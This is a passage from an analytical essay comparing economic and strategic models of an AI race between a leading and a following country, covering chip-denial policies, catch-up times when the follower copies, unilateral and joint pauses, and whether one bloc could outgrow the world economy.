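Sytsma also tested policies the follower could use to limit the gap. In each run that would have ended in a 100-fold gap, the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. "Full-stack denial" means restricting the leader's chips and other supplies to slow both its research and deployment. "Ecosystem containment" means keeping the leader's AI out of other markets through technical standards, purchasing rules and similar barriers. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy kept the gap below 100-fold for the full 20 years.

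| Policy | Strength | Self-reinforcing technology | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When existing technology speeds further progress, even strong denial usually fails, and it delays the 100-fold gap by only 1.3 years on average. If λₓ is well above zero, none of these policies makes it negative, so the lead keeps growing. In the other runs, strong denial nearly always works, though the last column is based on only about 80 runs.

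Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but the evidence is mixed. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial succeeds about 25% of the time if the follower acts early, roughly twice as often as when it acts at a fivefold gap. In the other runs, strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, while going from weak to strong denial triples the success rate.

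It is also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would cut the leader off from chips. In the best-known policy of this kind, America's chip controls, the leader restricts the follower's access.

### Why catching up takes longer than the lag

Gan starts from a follower that copies much faster. If G is the gap on the capability index described earlier, which runs from 0 to 1, the follower advances each month by

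a + δG

where a is the progress it makes through its own research and δ is the share of the gap that it closes by copying. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly this speed. As it shrinks there is less to copy, so the follower slows down. Its speed falls at the rate δ, from a + δG₀ at the start to a when the two draw level, which takes

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

The formula is easier to use in terms of the lag. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, it would cover the gap in L months at its starting speed, where L is the lag. With s for the share of that speed that comes from copying, the formula becomes

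catch-up time = L × ln(1/(1 − s)) / s

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Catch-up time with a six-month lag |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| 50% | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 12 months |
| 94% | 18 months |

If copying provides 80% of the follower's starting speed, the follower would need six months at that speed and 30 months by its own research alone. It needs 12 months because copying accounts for most of its progress at first and very little at the end.

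Gan's model takes the 12 months as an input, however, and Gan infers the 80% from them. The 12 months come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, which put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if America halted. The group gave no calculation, but reasoned that much of China's progress comes from distillation and from algorithms that Americans discovered. If the catch-up time is a year, a four-month lag implies that 94% of Chinese progress comes from copying, and an eight-month lag implies 58%.

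Gan's full version also lets computing power grow and lets AI speed up research. There, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from copying, and the follower does its own research at the pace the leader would reach with only 1.7% of its compute. That 1.7% seems too low for China. Even the 11-to-1 American advantage in Anthropic's policy paper would leave China with 9%. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so with 9% China would do research at about 0.3 times the leader's pace. Gan calculates that a follower at 0.27 times the leader's pace, still six months behind, would catch up in 9.1 months. If Chinese researchers make equally good use of their chips, nine months is a better estimate than 12. The time would be shorter still if the American advantage in compute is less than 11 to 1.

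### Spending a lead on slowing down

In Gan's model, a leader can halt alone for 12 months to make its AI safer, by which time the follower has caught up.

The leader can slow down for longer if it doesn't stop completely. The follower can no longer copy the leader once it catches up, so it can't overtake a leader that progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. Gan calculates that the leader needs to put only about 0.86% of its compute into research to stay ahead, compared with 50% at full speed. At that level, though, the leader would end up with almost no time to respond if anything went wrong. If it puts 5% of its compute into research and 25% into safety, the catch-up time never drops below 4.5 months.

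How much slowing down reduces the danger depends on whether the follower's AI remains dangerous after the leader finishes. Gan's scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe from a leader developing AI at full speed. Adding a racing follower raises the total to 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research continuing, lowers that to 29% if the leader's arrival at the top of the index also ends the danger from the follower's AI. If the follower also continues to the top, the pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

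The timing of a slowdown also matters, and on this Gan's results conflict with the advice of the AI Futures Project, which supplied the inputs. The group most wants to slow down late, when AI is more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. Gan simulated two rules that slow the leader late. A monthly ceiling on risk raised the total chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and a requirement to do research with older models raised it to 87%. Both rules make the leader's own AI safer, but they hold the leader at high capability while an unrestrained follower catches up. The AI Futures Project points out that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones by giving them less to copy, but Gan's model already includes that effect.

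If both countries pause together, neither loses ground, and the pause can last much longer. But Gan assumes that both keep adding chips, with compute doubling every six months. If the follower breaks the agreement and secretly resumes research, it will catch up faster the longer the pause has lasted:

| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
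| 6 | 10.3 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

After 24 months, the follower has 16 times as much compute, so its own research runs four times as fast, but it copies no faster than before. The capability gap is the same as on the first day, yet the leader has less than half as long to discover the cheating and respond. Inspectors who need ten months to detect a secret programme would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow after a year.

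Gan estimates how long such an agreement could last by comparing the cost of monitoring with what each country gains from cooperating. With made-up values for both, the agreement lasts 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the countries would never agree. Only the direction of these changes is informative. The table also suggests that the catch-up time would stop falling if the agreement froze the number of chips as well as research, though Gan doesn't simulate this.

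The leader's position is weaker if its rival has more compute of its own. A follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader and no need to copy, would reach the leader's current level in 4.4 months. It would take less than six months because both countries have more chips now than the leader had when it made the same progress.

### A six-month lag through the whole takeoff

As described earlier, a constant six-month lag becomes a growing gap on Gan's index. Copying reduces this growth only slightly. At full speed, the leader's capability after t months is

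F(t) = −log₁₀(1 − 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1))

which rises from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The third column of the next table follows from this formula for a follower exactly six months behind, F(t) − F(t − 6). The last two columns come from solving Gan's equations for the follower that copies. All the gaps are calculations from the paper's equations and parameters, not results that Gan reports.

| Months since the start | Leader's capability | Gap with the lag fixed at six months | Gap with copying | Lag with copying |
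|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 6 months |
| 6 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 5.9 months |
| 12 | 0.294 | 0.195 | 0.188 | 5.7 months |
| 18 | 1 | 0.706 | 0.645 | 4.9 months |

With a fixed lag, the gap on the capability index grows about twelvefold. Copying shortens the lag by more than a month, because a wider gap gives the follower more to copy, yet the gap still grows elevenfold. Anyone who tracked only the lag in months would wrongly conclude that the follower was catching up.

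The leader can still have time to pause before the follower catches up, even when the lag has shrunk. By the end of a full-speed race, the follower is where the leader was 4.9 months earlier, but it would need about ten months to reach the leader's current level, down from 12 at the start.

### Whether one country could outgrow the world

In a 2025 analysis for Forethought, Tom Davidson asked whether the leading country could come to dominate through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. Once AI and robots can do all work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output. Davidson describes this with

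Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k is the same for every country. This is the accelerating path 1/(T − t) again, with larger economies further along it, so the ratio between two countries keeps growing.

A group of countries can still outgrow a single large one. America produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries trade freely with one another, they form a larger economy and outgrow America. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. America and its allies already produce that much together. Davidson thinks America alone might reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take America to about 70%.

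A bare majority isn't worth much, though. Davidson's equation implies that a bloc has to grow by the following factors before it produces 90% of world output:

| Bloc's share of world output at the start | Growth needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|
| 51% | 196-fold |
| 60% | 16-fold |
| 70% | 6-fold |

During a 196-fold expansion, the other side would have many chances to win over members of the bloc, copy its technology or resist in other ways. A bloc that starts with 70% is in a much stronger position.

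One objection Davidson considers is that no country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries. If trade stopped suddenly, output might fall to a third of its previous level everywhere. Davidson argues that a leader might accept this, because an economy that doubles every year or faster would soon recover, and the leader's share of world output needn't fall. Another objection is that the members of a winning bloc might worry that a majority of them would later do the same to the rest. A shared ideology or binding commitments could reassure them.

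Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. American companies would earn more by selling AI abroad than by keeping it at home. Their AI might direct workers in German factories to build new kinds of robots, and Germany would then have both the robots and the skills to make them. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks America and its allies would most likely do this by extending their controls on AI chips.

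In an online discussion of the Forethought article, Kokotajlo argued that no such effort would be needed. German engineers would take months to work out how a new machine was made, and by then the leader would have replaced it with something better. Davidson replied that the Germans would have AI too. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months behind would be far too weak if the leader were already advancing a hundred times faster than normal. Davidson agreed that copying might then be too slow, but he expected Germany to get nearly equal AI once software progress levelled off. Germany could still catch up if building the new factories and robots took years.

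Their disagreement is therefore about how fast factories can multiply. Suppose the leader has a quarter of the world's industry and gets six months of automated expansion before anyone else can begin. Its share rises to only about 32% if its industry doubles once a year, but to 57% if it doubles every three months, which is enough in Davidson's model to outgrow everyone else. Davidson first guessed a doubling time of about a year but later found faster growth more plausible. Nobody has built factories that multiply like this, so there is no evidence to settle the question.

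Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a successful leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space before others reached the limits of technology and caught up. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources, especially if others understood the stakes.

### How much depends on copying

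The authors treat copying very differently, and several of their main results follow from that choice.

| | How the follower copies | Result that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sytsma | At most, it closes about a quarter of the technology gap a year; in most runs the gap feeds itself faster than copying closes it | Most leads grow, and about half become 100-fold |
| Gan | It closes about a tenth of the gap each month | A halted leader stays ahead for twice as long as its lag |
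| Davidson | Not at all in the basic equation | The larger economy leaves the smaller one behind |

Copying alone would close half of a gap in six and a half months at Gan's rate, but would take more than two years at the fastest rate in Sytsma's range. The comparison is rough because the two scales measure different things, but the rates differ enough to change results.

We can see this by putting Gan's rate into Sytsma's example of a lead that grows through deployment and learning. With plentiful hardware, the two sides of the condition are 0.81 and about 0.26, so the lead grows. With a hardware shortage, they are 0.09 and about 0.13, so the lead fades. Fast copying of AI models therefore wouldn't always stop the growth of a lead when the leader learns a lot from using its AI, but in this example it would if chips were scarce.

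Copying has less effect on the growing gap in Gan's model, because the gap comes from the acceleration that Gan assumes. It appears both with a fixed lag and with a follower that gets most of its initial progress from the leader.

Sytsma and Gan both keep the rate of copying constant over time, although Davidson and Kokotajlo's exchange suggests that it would change as both sides got better AI. The rate could also fall if the leader guarded its technology more closely. When Gan halved it to test this, the catch-up time rose from 12 months to 14.9, so even a very successful security campaign would give a halted leader only about three more months.
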